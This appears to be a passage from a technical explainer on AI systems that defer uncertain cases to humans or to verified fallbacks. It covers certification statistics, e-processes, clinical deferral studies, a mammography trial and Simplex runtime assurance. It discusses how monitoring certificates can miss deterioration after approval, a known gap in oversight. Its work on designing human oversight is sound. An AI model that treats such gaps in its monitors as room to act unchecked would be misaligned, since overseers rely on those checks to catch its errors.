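In the 2024 model, the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe, and its regret measures how its actions compare with the mentor's in the same situations. A real agent also has a task to perform, and its actions affect which situations it faces next. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two unlabelled doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent without help can learn which is which only by going through one and risking being stuck with the low reward.

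The 2025 paper runs the mentor and the agent separately from the same start and compares their total rewards. If the agent picks the wrong door and the mentor picks the good one, the mentor earns more on every later step. Comparing them in the same situations would hide the agent's bad choice, because every action behind the wrong door earns the same low reward and a mentor there would do no better.

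The paper proves that an algorithm with the same structure also works by this measure. The proof splits the agent's shortfall in reward into the loss from taking worse actions than the mentor would take in the agent's situations and the loss from having reached worse situations. Local generalization now also requires an action borrowed from a similar situation to have similar consequences. If a single step goes differently, the agent could lose all the remaining reward, which is at most *T*. The earlier result limits the total chance of such steps, so the expected loss is at most about *T* times that limit.

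Because the limit approaches zero, the average shortfall per step does too. The total shortfall can still grow, but only to roughly *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). The number of questions has the same exponent. With ten numbers per situation, the agent would ask on about 53% of a million steps, down from 72% in the 2024 version.

Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. Building the list of policies takes too much computation, and the agent must know the class of policies and observe its situation fully. It also needs an exact measure of how far a new situation is from earlier ones, in effect a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases. The right measure depends on the task. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone will treat a dangerous case as familiar.

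### "Knows what it knows" learning

Li, Littman and Walsh had already posed a stricter version of this problem in *Knows What It Knows* (2008). Their learner may answer "I don't know", after which it sees the correct answer. Any other answer must be accurate to within a chosen margin, and one inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure. The number of "I don't know" answers must stay below a fixed limit whatever cases arrive.

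A simple method works when the list of possible rules is finite, the true rule is on it and the labels contain no noise. If all the remaining rules agree, the learner gives their answer. Otherwise, it defers to the mentor and deletes the rules that were wrong. Each deferral removes at least one rule, so a list of *N* rules leads to at most *N* − 1 deferrals.

Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one customer starts fights unless a certain peacemaker is also present. With ten customers, there are 10 × 9 = 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the owner can learn to predict every fight with at most 89 deferrals. Memorising the outcome for each possible group of customers could take 1,024 deferrals.

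Noisy labels require more deferrals. For example, the paper's bound requires 738 tosses to estimate a biased coin's probability of landing heads to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

Never making a mistake can also require many deferrals. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, consider a rule that is positive for exactly one of about a million possible inputs. A learner that must never err has to defer on every new input until it finds the positive one. If it may make one mistake, it can answer "negative" each time and never defer. For a list of *N* rules, allowing *k* mistakes reduces the maximum number of deferrals to (*k* + 1) times the (*k* + 1)th root of *N*. With a million rules, the maximum is 999,999 deferrals if no mistakes are allowed, 2,000 if one is allowed and 300 if two are.

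This trade-off is worthwhile only if the learner survives its mistakes. Plaut and colleagues relax the requirement differently, allowing more mistakes but only in situations similar to ones the mentor has already handled.

### Labels that arrive only after deferral

Sayedi and colleagues assume that the learner sees the right answer after every case. In practice, the right answer often comes from deferring, because a person or stronger model then works it out. When the system acts alone, there may be nobody to check its answer.

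The labelled cases are then a misleading sample. In the four-group example under Chow's rule, the system would have been wrong on 25% of the cases it defers, compared with 2.5% of those it accepts. If the error rate among the accepted cases later rose to 10%, the labels would not show it.

Missing labels are less of a problem before the system is first certified. While a person handles every case, the software can record what it would have answered, so the operator gets labels for cases on both sides of any threshold. After certification, the operator stops getting labels for the cases the software handles itself, unless someone checks a sample of them.

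Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, study this problem for a device such as a smart speaker that can send difficult requests to a larger model. Their learner keeps every classifier that it has not yet seen make a mistake. If these all agree, it gives their shared answer. If they disagree, it defers with a small probability *p* and otherwise uses one of their answers. A classifier's answer can itself be to defer, so some cases can go to the larger model permanently, whereas "knows what it knows" learning treats deferral as temporary.

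With *p* = 1%, there is about a 5% chance that random checks have missed all of a classifier's mistakes after it has made 300 on such cases. More random deferrals catch bad classifiers sooner but create more work. For *N* classifiers and *T* cases, the number of mistakes grows like *N* ÷ *p* and the number of unnecessary deferrals like *pT*. Halving *p* therefore halves the unnecessary deferrals but doubles the limit on mistakes. Gangrade and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this trade-off in how the two quantities grow with *T*. Their method learns from mistakes after they happen, so it suits tasks where a small number of errors is tolerable.

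### Checking until the test passes

An operator who collects labels one at a time will want to certify the system as soon as possible, but the binomial certificates described earlier assume a sample size fixed in advance. Suppose an operator with a 5% risk limit and δ = 5% tests a threshold after 59 accepted cases and, if it fails, tests it again after 93, 124 and 153. Each test is valid alone, but if the true risk is just above 5%, the chance that at least one of the four passes is about 11%.

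More checks make a false positive more likely. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated studies of a treatment with no effect and checked each one 100 times as data arrived. Stopping at the first result below the usual 5% significance level gave a false positive in 37.6% of studies. An outsider may be unable to detect this problem, because the data alone may not show how the researchers decided when to stop (*Hypothesis testing with e-values*, 2024).

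An operator can allow for a fixed schedule of checks by dividing δ among them. An e-process needs no schedule. It is a running score that the operator can check after every case, and it works like a gambler's wealth:

1. Start with a wealth of 1, and choose a bet λ between 0 and 1 ÷ (1 − α). The operator may change λ later, but only before seeing the next label.
2. After each labelled case that clears the threshold, multiply the wealth by 1 + λα if the answer was right and by 1 − λ(1 − α) if it was wrong.
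3. Certify the threshold when the wealth reaches 1 ÷ δ.

If the true risk is *r*, the average multiplier is 1 − λ(*r* − α). This is at most 1 when *r* is at or above the limit α, so a system that misses its target cannot increase the wealth on average. By Ville's inequality, from 1939, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1 ÷ δ is then at most δ. To see why, suppose δ is 5% and the operator stops each run when the wealth reaches 20. If more than 5% of runs reached 20, the average wealth would be more than 1, which is impossible.

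For a 5% limit, a bet of λ = 0.842 multiplies the wealth by about 1.042 for a right answer and by 0.2 for a wrong one. With δ = 5%, the wealth must reach 20. The price of unlimited checking is a larger sample:

| Errors so far | Accepted cases needed, one planned check | Accepted cases needed, e-process |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 |
| 1 | 93 | 113 |
| 2 | 124 | 153 |
| 3 | 153 | 193 |

In Patra and Jha's simulation, an e-process gave false positives in 2.2% of studies. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that a test designed for a known schedule of checks can be more powerful, so an e-process is most useful when the operator doesn't know the schedule in advance.

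### How long certification takes

The time to a certificate depends mainly on the gap between the true risk and the limit. With the bet above and a true risk of 1%, the wealth reaches 20 after about 120 cases on average. If the true risk is 4%, even the best bet needs roughly 2,700 cases. The bet of 0.842 would be too large in that case, and the wealth would tend to shrink even though the system meets the limit.

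A bad bet slows certification but doesn't make false approvals more likely. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports simulations in which the average time to certify a group of AI agents ranged from 15 tasks with a good bet to 404 with a poor one. An operator who doesn't know the true risk can divide the starting wealth among several bets and add up the results. With ten equal shares, one good bet has to grow 200-fold instead of 20-fold to reach the certification threshold on its own.

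In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) apply the method to language models that keep learning while in use. They run a separate e-process for each of 15 thresholds, divide δ among them, and use the most lenient threshold that has passed. The system releases nothing until one passes. An automatic checker scores every output before release, so deferred cases also get labels. This works only for errors the checker can recognise, such as violations of a hospital assistant's dosage rules.

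Khosravi and Huo report that their method was the only one of ten that stayed within the required bound and still released answers in every test setting. Their bound on the error rate among released answers is the limit plus a margin that shrinks as the system releases more answers and an allowance for how much the system's reliability may drift. The guarantee holds only if the operator sets that allowance high enough.

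When people provide the labels, the operator can run an e-process on a random sample of accepted cases. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) develops a related method in which the system selects the cases that people label.

### Deterioration after certification

An e-process does not require the cases to be independent. Its guarantee concerns a system whose risk on every case, given everything seen so far, is at or above the limit. If a system is good at first and then gets worse, a certificate that was correct when issued may be out of date a week later.

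Later errors do not cancel the certificate, because Ville's inequality concerns whether the wealth ever reaches 1 ÷ δ. Bhardwaj and colleagues confirmed this by giving their software 340 failures in a row after certification, and it still reported the system as certified. Watching the wealth would also do little to reveal later errors. In the example, the wealth is close to 10¹⁸ after 1,000 right answers, and 24 consecutive errors would be needed to bring it below 20.

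The operator therefore needs a separate alarm. One option is a second e-process that bets on errors, multiplying its wealth by 4 after each wrong answer and by 0.84 after each right one. If the risk stays at or below 5%, the chance that this wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This e-process has the opposite weakness, since a long run of right answers leaves it with almost no wealth when errors become more frequent. Restarting it regularly fixes this, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

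Khosravi and Huo also restart their certificates at planned times so that old evidence expires. To keep the total chance of a false approval at δ, they give the first period 61% of δ, the second 15% and the third 7%. Each new certificate therefore requires stronger evidence than the one before. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) reweights calibration cases to match a different mix of cases in use. Like the reweighting described earlier, this cannot correct for a system that has become worse at the same kind of case.

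Even a newly started alarm takes time to detect a rise in errors. If the risk jumps from 5% to 20%, the error-betting process needs roughly 25 audited cases to reach the alarm threshold of 20. If people audit 1% of accepted cases, the system handles about 2,500 cases in that time and gets about 500 wrong. An operator might accept that many mislabelled photographs, but where a single error could be catastrophic, the case has to go to the mentor, or to a backup controller already proved safe, before the system acts.

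## Clinical cases handed back to clinicians

Plaut and colleagues measure their agent against its mentor, so they don't count the mentor's mistakes. But a wrong decision is just as bad for a patient whether a doctor or software makes it. A hospital that sends uncertain cases to clinicians therefore needs to know the error rate across all cases, including those the clinicians decide.

In *READY or Not* (2026), Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues estimate such a rate for AI agents that audit patient records. Most of them work at Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. One audit asks whether a patient in intensive care developed an acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent must find the time of the scan, compare the patient's creatinine before and after it, check for chronic dialysis and apply a clinical guideline.

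The agent then answers "yes", "no" or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and states its confidence. The software accepts the audit if the confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise sends it to a clinician. An indeterminate verdict can be correct, for example when the record lacks the necessary data, and doesn't by itself trigger a deferral.

### The reliability of the whole system

Let *c* be the coverage, *a* the accuracy on accepted cases (1 minus the selective risk) and *h* the review success, meaning the share of deferred cases that end with the right result. The reliability of the agent and the reviewers together is

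*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

If the system accepts 700 of 1,000 audits and 85% of those are right, that gives 595 correct audits. Reviewers who get 90% of the other 300 right add 270, for an overall reliability of 86.5%, while reviewers who get 70% right add 210, for 80.5%. The selective risk is 15% in both cases, so a certificate for the threshold would be the same.

Review can also make the result worse. If the agent would have been right on 75% of the deferred audits, it would have reached 82% alone, compared with 80.5% with the weaker reviewers. Learning to defer is based on the same comparison between agent and reviewer, applied here to the deferred cases as a group.

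Because *R* is a weighted average of *a* and *h*, it can't exceed the larger of the two. Chatrath and colleagues assume that review succeeds 90% of the time, and none of their agents reached 90% accuracy on accepted cases at any threshold. No policy in their study can therefore be more than 90% reliable, and a policy reaches 90% only if it sends every case to review.

The agent runs on every case before anyone decides whether to review it, so the average cost per case is the cost of the run plus (1 − *c*) times the cost of a review. If every review costs the same, the cheapest policy that meets a reliability target is the one with the fewest reviews.

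### Choosing a threshold on one half and testing it on the other

Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 agents on 750 audits with known answers. The threshold acts only after an audit is finished, so they could try every threshold on the same saved runs. For each agent, they:

1. split the cases at random into two halves of 375, using the same split for all agents;
2. found the threshold on the first half that needed the least review while keeping estimated reliability at least five points above the target;
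3. froze that threshold;
4. applied it to the second half and computed a 95% Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the accuracy of the accepted audits;
5. put that bound into the formula with the assumed 90% for reviewed audits, and qualified the policy if the result reached the target.

This is the single-threshold certificate used for the language-model judges, reversed to give a lower bound on accuracy. The five-point margin addresses the problem that made Jung and colleagues' observed-error rule fail half the time. Across 31 targets and 16 agents, 95% of policies qualified with the margin, compared with 46% without it.

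The main comparison is between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at a 76% target. The accuracy rows for the second half and for accepted audits follow from the published figures.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review, first half | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Accuracy without review, second half | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Audits sent to review | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Accuracy on accepted audits | 83.7% | 78.1% |
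| Estimated reliability with review | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Lower bound on reliability | 82.6% | 79.7% |
| Lowest review success that still qualifies | 67.7% | 80.5% |

For Sonnet 5, the software accepted 264 audits, of which 221 were right. The lower bound on that accuracy is about 79.5%, so the bound for the whole system is 0.704 × 79.5% + 0.296 × 90% = 82.6%. The calculation treats the 29.6% review share as exact. That share would vary slightly in another sample, but a change of five points would move Sonnet 5's reliability by only about 0.3 points.

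GPT-5.4 needs a third more review than Sonnet 5 because its confidence is worse at separating right audits from wrong ones. It scored 0.601 on the first half, against 0.681 for Sonnet 5, on Shen's ranking measure, where 0.5 is no better than chance. As a result, it needs 392 reviews per 1,000 audits, compared with 296 for Sonnet 5. If each review took 20 minutes, the extra 96 would take a clinician 32 hours.

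However, the two agents were nearly tied only on the first half, which Chatrath and colleagues used to pick them as a pair. On the second half, Sonnet 5 was ahead by about six points. The review shares are still comparable because the thresholds come from the first half, but Sonnet 5's higher reliability in the table reflects both its higher accuracy and its better ranking.

The two review shares are also not the smallest that could have worked. A more lenient threshold for Sonnet 5, chosen for a target of 71%, sent only 12.0% of audits to review and had a lower bound of 78.3%, which is also above 76%. An operator could learn this only by looking at the second half, and would then need fresh cases to qualify that threshold. GPT-5.4's threshold for the 71% target sent 12.5% to review and failed even that target, with a lower bound of 69.3%.

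A system can also meet its overall target with a high error rate among the cases it accepts. GPT-5.4 qualifies although about 22% of the audits that nobody reviews are wrong. An operator who needs to limit those errors has to certify selective risk separately.

The policies for two other agents were not useful. GLM-5.2's policy sent 10.9% of audits to review and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, just above the target, but its lower bound was 72.5%. With so few audits under review, even perfect reviewers could not have raised the bound to 76%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, and on the first half no threshold short of full review reached the target plus the margin. Its policy therefore sent every audit to a clinician and qualified at exactly 90%, a figure that comes entirely from the assumption.

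Chatrath and colleagues also tried a cruder rule, which sent every indeterminate verdict to review, along with any "yes" or "no" below a confidence threshold. It did about as well as a threshold on confidence alone. They expected it to waste reviewers' time, but it sent 48.9% of verdicts to review on average, compared with 53.0% for confidence alone. The type of verdict was a useful warning, since indeterminate verdicts were right only 49.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for the others.

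### The assumed 90%

No clinician reviewed any of the deferred audits. Chatrath and colleagues state that the 90% is an assumption, and the 95% confidence level applies only to the accepted cases. They repeated the procedure with other values, choosing new thresholds each time. The second column below shows averages over all agents and targets, and the last two columns are for the 76% target.

| Assumed review success | Average share reviewed | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
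|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76.3% | 41.6% | 68.8% |
| 85% | 65.1% | 29.6% | 49.9% |
| 90% | 53.0% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| 95% | 44.6% | 25.6% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 38.9% | 25.6% | 27.2% |

If reviewers were perfect, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 would need almost the same amount of review. With reviewers who are 80% accurate, GPT-5.4 needs 27 percentage points more review than Sonnet 5, and nine of the 16 agents can meet the 76% target only by sending every case to a clinician. The value of a better confidence score therefore depends heavily on reviewer accuracy, which nobody measured.

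An operator who has already frozen a threshold can instead look at the lowest review success rate at which the policy still qualifies. Sonnet 5's policy qualifies if reviewers get at least 67.7% of the deferred audits right. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna needs 89.0%, so its policy would fail if the assumed success rate were slightly more than one point too high.

The published figures imply that both agents would have been right on about 55% of the audits they deferred. The assumption therefore means that reviewers would do 35 percentage points better on those cases. That may be reasonable for an experienced clinician with enough time. But cases that are hard for an agent may also be hard for people, as the disagreements among Jung and colleagues' annotators suggest. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that review success may change with the threshold, and cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which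 people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone.

The definition of success matters as well. About 22% of the agents' runs had a serious fault in the process, such as skipping a required step, and some of these still reached the right verdict. When Chatrath and colleagues counted such audits as failures, the average review share rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. Sonnet 5 then needed 41.6% review at the 76% target and GPT-5.4 needed 46.9%, which halves the gap between them. (The paper's text describes the pair as undeployable under this definition, but its own table shows both agents qualifying.)

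### Clinicians who know that the model has deferred

Many forecasts of how well people and software will work together use old records of human decisions, on the assumption that a person who receives a deferred case will decide it as if the software did not exist. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states. About 70% were physicians, and most of the others were physician assistants or nurse practitioners.

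The cases came from 45 real patients who had gone to hospital with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these, or none. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's full record to establish the right diagnoses. Participants read a summary with laboratory results and a chest X-ray, judged how likely each condition was, and chose among antibiotics, diuretics and steroids.

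Every participant saw nine patients, the first three without AI advice. For the other six, a model gave a score for each of the three conditions. Jabbour and colleagues had picked out 28 of the model's 135 predictions, and the model was right on only 10% of those 28. Of the participants, 125 chosen at random saw all the model's predictions for their patients. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any of those 28 predictions.

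The researchers chose the deferred predictions by hand to study people's reactions without the complication of a weak confidence score. A real system would also hide some good advice, and people would lose the benefit of it. On the other 107 predictions, where the model was right 91% of the time, seeing its advice raised treatment accuracy from 76% to between 81% and 83%.

The table covers only the conditions with the 28 bad predictions. It gives false diagnoses and unneeded treatments as shares of the cases without the condition, and missed diagnoses and missed treatments as shares of the cases with it.

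| | No AI | Bad advice shown | Model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| False diagnoses | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the bad advice recovered most of the lost diagnostic accuracy. (A supplementary table gives 63%, 53% and 62% for the first row, which is the same pattern.) But compared with no AI, clinicians who knew the model had deferred made fewer false diagnoses and missed more real ones. These two changes nearly cancelled out in the overall accuracy figure.

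Unneeded treatments returned to their level without AI, but missed treatments rose from 31% to 42%, or 11 more untreated conditions for every 100 that needed treatment. This increase was statistically significant, while the increase in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, was not.

The study randomly assigned participants to see either bad advice or a deferral, and the two groups missed nearly the same share of treatments, 41% and 42% respectively. Replacing bad advice with a deferral therefore made little difference to missed treatments. The comparison with no AI is weaker because the cases without AI always came first, and participants may have become tired or changed their approach by the later cases.

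Jabbour and colleagues suggest several explanations. Clinicians may have taken a missing score as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to pass a check on what deferral meant before they could continue. They may also have given more weight to the conditions for which the model still displayed a score. Finally, the deferral message may have made cases seem harder, though average difficulty rose only slightly, from 1.17 without AI to 1.27 with deferral on a scale from 1 to 4.

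Bad advice may affect less experienced staff more. Among physician assistants and nurse practitioners, diagnostic accuracy was 51% with bad advice and 66% with deferral. Among physicians, the figures were 59% and 63%. The study was too small to test this difference, and it was an online survey of about 20 minutes, with no patient waiting for treatment.

Clinicians made every decision in this experiment, so it provides no evidence about cases that software handles alone. It does measure *h* for one set of deferred cases, and the value is far below 90%. If reviewers of the record audits got only 64% of the deferred cases right, Sonnet 5's lower bound would fall to 74.9% and GPT-5.4's to 69.5%, and neither would qualify at 76%. This only illustrates how much the lower bounds depend on the assumed value of *h*, because auditing a record with plenty of time is a different task from diagnosing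 a breathless patient from a summary.

With a single value of *h*, a missed treatment and an unneeded one also count as the same failure. Chatrath and colleagues' framework allows a separate limit on serious losses, which could be used to distinguish the two, but they did not use that limit in the record audits.

### What to tell people about a deferred case

A hospital can't easily change how difficult its deferred cases are, but it can change the message that goes with them. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) compared four messages in an earlier experiment on photographs taken by motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Roughly seven in ten of the photographs contain no animal because heat or wind set off the camera. A model filters out the empty ones and defers those it is unsure about.

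The 198 participants, recruited online, each saw 80 deferred photographs, 20 with each kind of message, and judged whether each one contained an animal. The researchers balanced the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half. They reported two of the four accuracies directly, and the other two follow approximately from their averages.

| | Model's prediction hidden | Model's prediction shown |
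|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 56% |
| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% | about 59% |

Telling people that the model had deferred, without showing its prediction, worked best. Bondi and colleagues suspect that participants expected a hard photograph and looked more carefully, but the study did not measure how long they spent.

Showing people the model's prediction lowered their accuracy because wrong predictions influenced them more than correct ones did. When deferral was not mentioned, a correct prediction raised their accuracy by 5.1 points and an incorrect one lowered it by 8.7. People already agreed with the model on most of the photographs it got right, so correct predictions could change fewer answers.

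The size of this effect depends on the equal split between right and wrong predictions. In a larger test set, the model was right on 57.7% of the photographs it deferred. With that mix, the loss from showing the prediction would be about 0.7 points instead of 1.8. If the model were right on about two thirds of the deferred cases, showing its prediction would start to help.

The same message seems to have helped in one experiment and done some harm in the other, but the two studies made different comparisons. Bondi and colleagues compared people who knew about the deferral with people who saw the same photograph without being told. Jabbour and colleagues had no group for whom the model's bad predictions were withheld without a message, so their results can't separate the effect of the message from the effect of seeing advice on only some of a patient's conditions. Each photograph in the Bondi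 study also had only one question, so there was no partial advice to distract participants.

Bondi and colleagues warn that their result may not carry over to other tasks or to experts. They gave the same survey to two specialists who work with the photographs, and both did better when they knew about the deferral, although the other effects were slightly different. A hospital would have to test its own wording of the deferral message. It would also have to decide whether to show the reviewer the software's answer, because that choice affects *h* and the reliability formula doesn't specify it.

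Average human accuracy can also be a misleading guide to accuracy on deferred cases. Volunteers who had labelled the whole collection of photographs agreed with the consensus 96.1% of the time. On the deferred photographs, participants were right about 60% of the time, after adjusting for how often the model was right on such photographs in the larger set, which is barely better than the model's 57.7%. Some of the drop comes from using different people, but a planner who put 96.1% into the formula would badly overestimate what review adds.

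Even with about 1% of photographs deferred, Bondi and colleagues estimate that people would check around 1,000 a month instead of 109,000, which would take at most three hours instead of 302. Poor review barely affects overall reliability when so few cases are deferred, but it affects it a great deal in the record audits, where 30% to 40% of cases go to review.

### A randomised trial of the whole policy

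Both experiments measured one part of a system under artificial conditions. The Swedish MASAI trial tested a complete policy on women who came for routine breast screening. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard. In the other, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read mammograms with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

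A radiologist read every mammogram, so coverage, as used here, was zero. The score determined only whether a second person also read it. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* puts the share of mammograms with a single reader at about 90%. That gives an average of 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of 2. This 45% reduction is close to the measured 44.2% reported in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

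The final results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of the last one. They include the cancers the radiologists missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned between April 2021 and December 2022.

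| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got a normal result) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether the new policy could raise the rate of interval cancers by more than an agreed margin of 20%. The measured rate was 12% lower than under the old policy, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the new policy narrowly passed.

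The policy has not been shown to prevent interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer, 82 against 93, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. An expert panel's paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, notes that it was not statistically significant. If the true rates were those in the table, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference.

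The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger, but nearly all of the improvement comes from extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening finds. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would otherwise have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The expert panel considers a real benefit more likely because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Fewer cancers at the next screening round would be better evidence of a benefit.

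A certificate for the risk score would cover less than the MASAI trial did. It could put an upper limit on how often a mammogram below the threshold belongs to a woman with cancer, provided that someone had followed enough such women for two years. It would not cover radiologists who read less carefully after seeing a low score or who look only at the areas the software has marked. If either happened in MASAI, the trial's results already include the missed cancers, because the trial followed the women as well as the score.

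A certificate compares an error rate with a chosen limit, so a system can meet a 5% limit while doing worse than the people it replaces. MASAI instead compared the new policy with the existing one, in similar women over the same period. It also measured how much reading the radiologists did, whereas the record audits only forecast what share of cases clinicians would review.

The trial can't separate the effects of the risk score and the marks on the images, since the AI group got both. Its results also apply to one combination of software, thresholds and readers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the first results, from an interim safety check on 80,033 women, as 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The results on interval cancers did not come until January 2026, almost five years after the first women joined. If a clinic updates the software, it can test a new threshold fairly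 quickly on saved mammograms with known outcomes, but it has to follow another group of women for two years to learn how its radiologists perform with the new version.

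## Switching to a verified fallback in aircraft and cars

A radiologist can take as long as needed to read a mammogram, but there may be only seconds to act when an aircraft is diving towards a hillside or a car is closing on a stopped lorry. Engineers therefore often build the fallback into the machine as a simpler, verified controller.

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the best-known design of this kind in 2001 and called it Simplex. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha's introductory example is sorting a list. A fast new sorting program may have bugs, so a simple check tests whether its output is in order. If it isn't, a slow but verified program sorts the list again, so the final list is always right.

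Unlike a list, which can be thrown away if it is bad, a command to a vehicle has to be checked before it takes effect, because the vehicle will already have moved by the time anyone sees the result.

### Recoverable states

The general name for this approach is runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the Simplex version as an unverified main controller, a verified backup controller, a monitor that watches for imminent danger, and a switch. A state, such as a particular position and speed, is recoverable if the backup could take over there and keep the system safe from then on. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance* (2022) gives the switching rule, which the computer applies at regular intervals:

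1. Take the main controller's proposed command and predict the state one interval later.
2. If that state is recoverable, carry out the command.
3. Otherwise, carry out the backup's command instead.

Suppose the vehicle starts in a recoverable state. If the computer accepts a command, the next state is recoverable too. If it rejects one, the vehicle is still in a recoverable state, so the backup can keep it safe. The same reasoning applies at every later check. It doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so that controller could be a neural network, a faulty program or a person.

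Engineers can sometimes describe the recoverable states with a formula. When that is too hard, the computer can simulate the backup from the predicted state and check whether the vehicle stays out of danger.

### When a car has to brake

If a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and its backup can only brake in a straight line at 6 m/s², it needs 30² ÷ (2 × 6) = 75 m to stop. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the car travels another 3 m between checks. The backup must therefore take over at the first check where the clear distance ahead is less than 78 m. At 80 m, the main controller may continue until the next check, when 77 m will remain. The backup must then take over, because waiting for another check would leave only 74 m.

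The calculation assumes that the main controller keeps the car's speed constant until the switch, the brakes work at once, the distance reading is exact, the road is dry and the obstacle is standing still. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Clear distance at which the backup must take over |
|---|---|
| As above | 78 m |
| The main controller may accelerate at 3 m/s² before the switch | 79.5 m |
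| The distance reading may be 2 m too long | 80 m |
| The brakes take 0.5 s to respond | 93 m |
| The road allows only 3 m/s² of braking | 153 m |

If the monitor assumes a dry road and the road is wet, the car will start braking at 78 m and hit the obstacle at about 21 m/s (75 km/h). If a vehicle is coming the wrong way down the lane, braking isn't enough because the stopped car would still be in its path, so the backup would have to steer as well.

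The monitor also needs enough sensor range. If fog limits the sensors to 60 m, the car can't detect an obstacle just beyond that, so it should assume there is one and stay below about 26 m/s.

### A certificate for the present state

Unlike the statistical certificates in earlier sections, the braking certificate has no δ and needs no calibration set. It certifies that the backup can stop the car in time from its present state, which is more suitable than an average error rate when harm is irreversible. Plaut and colleagues' agent has to learn from a mentor which situations are dangerous, but here engineers supply that knowledge in advance, as a model of the vehicle and its surroundings.

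The guarantee holds only within that model, which assumes that obstacles don't appear inside the stopping distance. If a load falls off a lorry 50 m ahead, the car goes straight from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one and hits the load at about 17 m/s even if it brakes perfectly.

Sensing errors are a more routine problem. At ten checks a second, a car makes 36,000 checks an hour. If 0.1% of them overstate the distance by a dangerous amount, that is 36 bad readings an hour, although many would be consecutive and most would occur with nothing close ahead. A statistical certificate could bound the sensor's error rate, but any guarantee for the whole car would then be statistical too.

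### Pulling an aircraft out of a dive

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies the same idea to military aircraft. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes its backup as a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. The main controller is usually the pilot, so the system takes over from a person, who may be disoriented or unconscious.

An aircraft diving at 30° and 200 m/s loses 100 m of height every second. If rolling upright takes 1.5 seconds, the aircraft loses 150 m during the roll. Pulling out at five times the force of gravity takes about another 135 m. Over flat ground, the backup must therefore start at a height of about 285 m, less than three seconds before impact. Waiting that long gives the pilot as much freedom as possible, but there is no time to ask whether the dive is deliberate.

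The US Air Force has flown Auto GCAS on F-16 fighters since 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. Those recoveries are good evidence that the manoeuvre works in real emergencies. But calculating a failure rate would also require a count of the crashes the system failed to prevent, and the recoveries don't show how often it interrupted a pilot who was in no danger.

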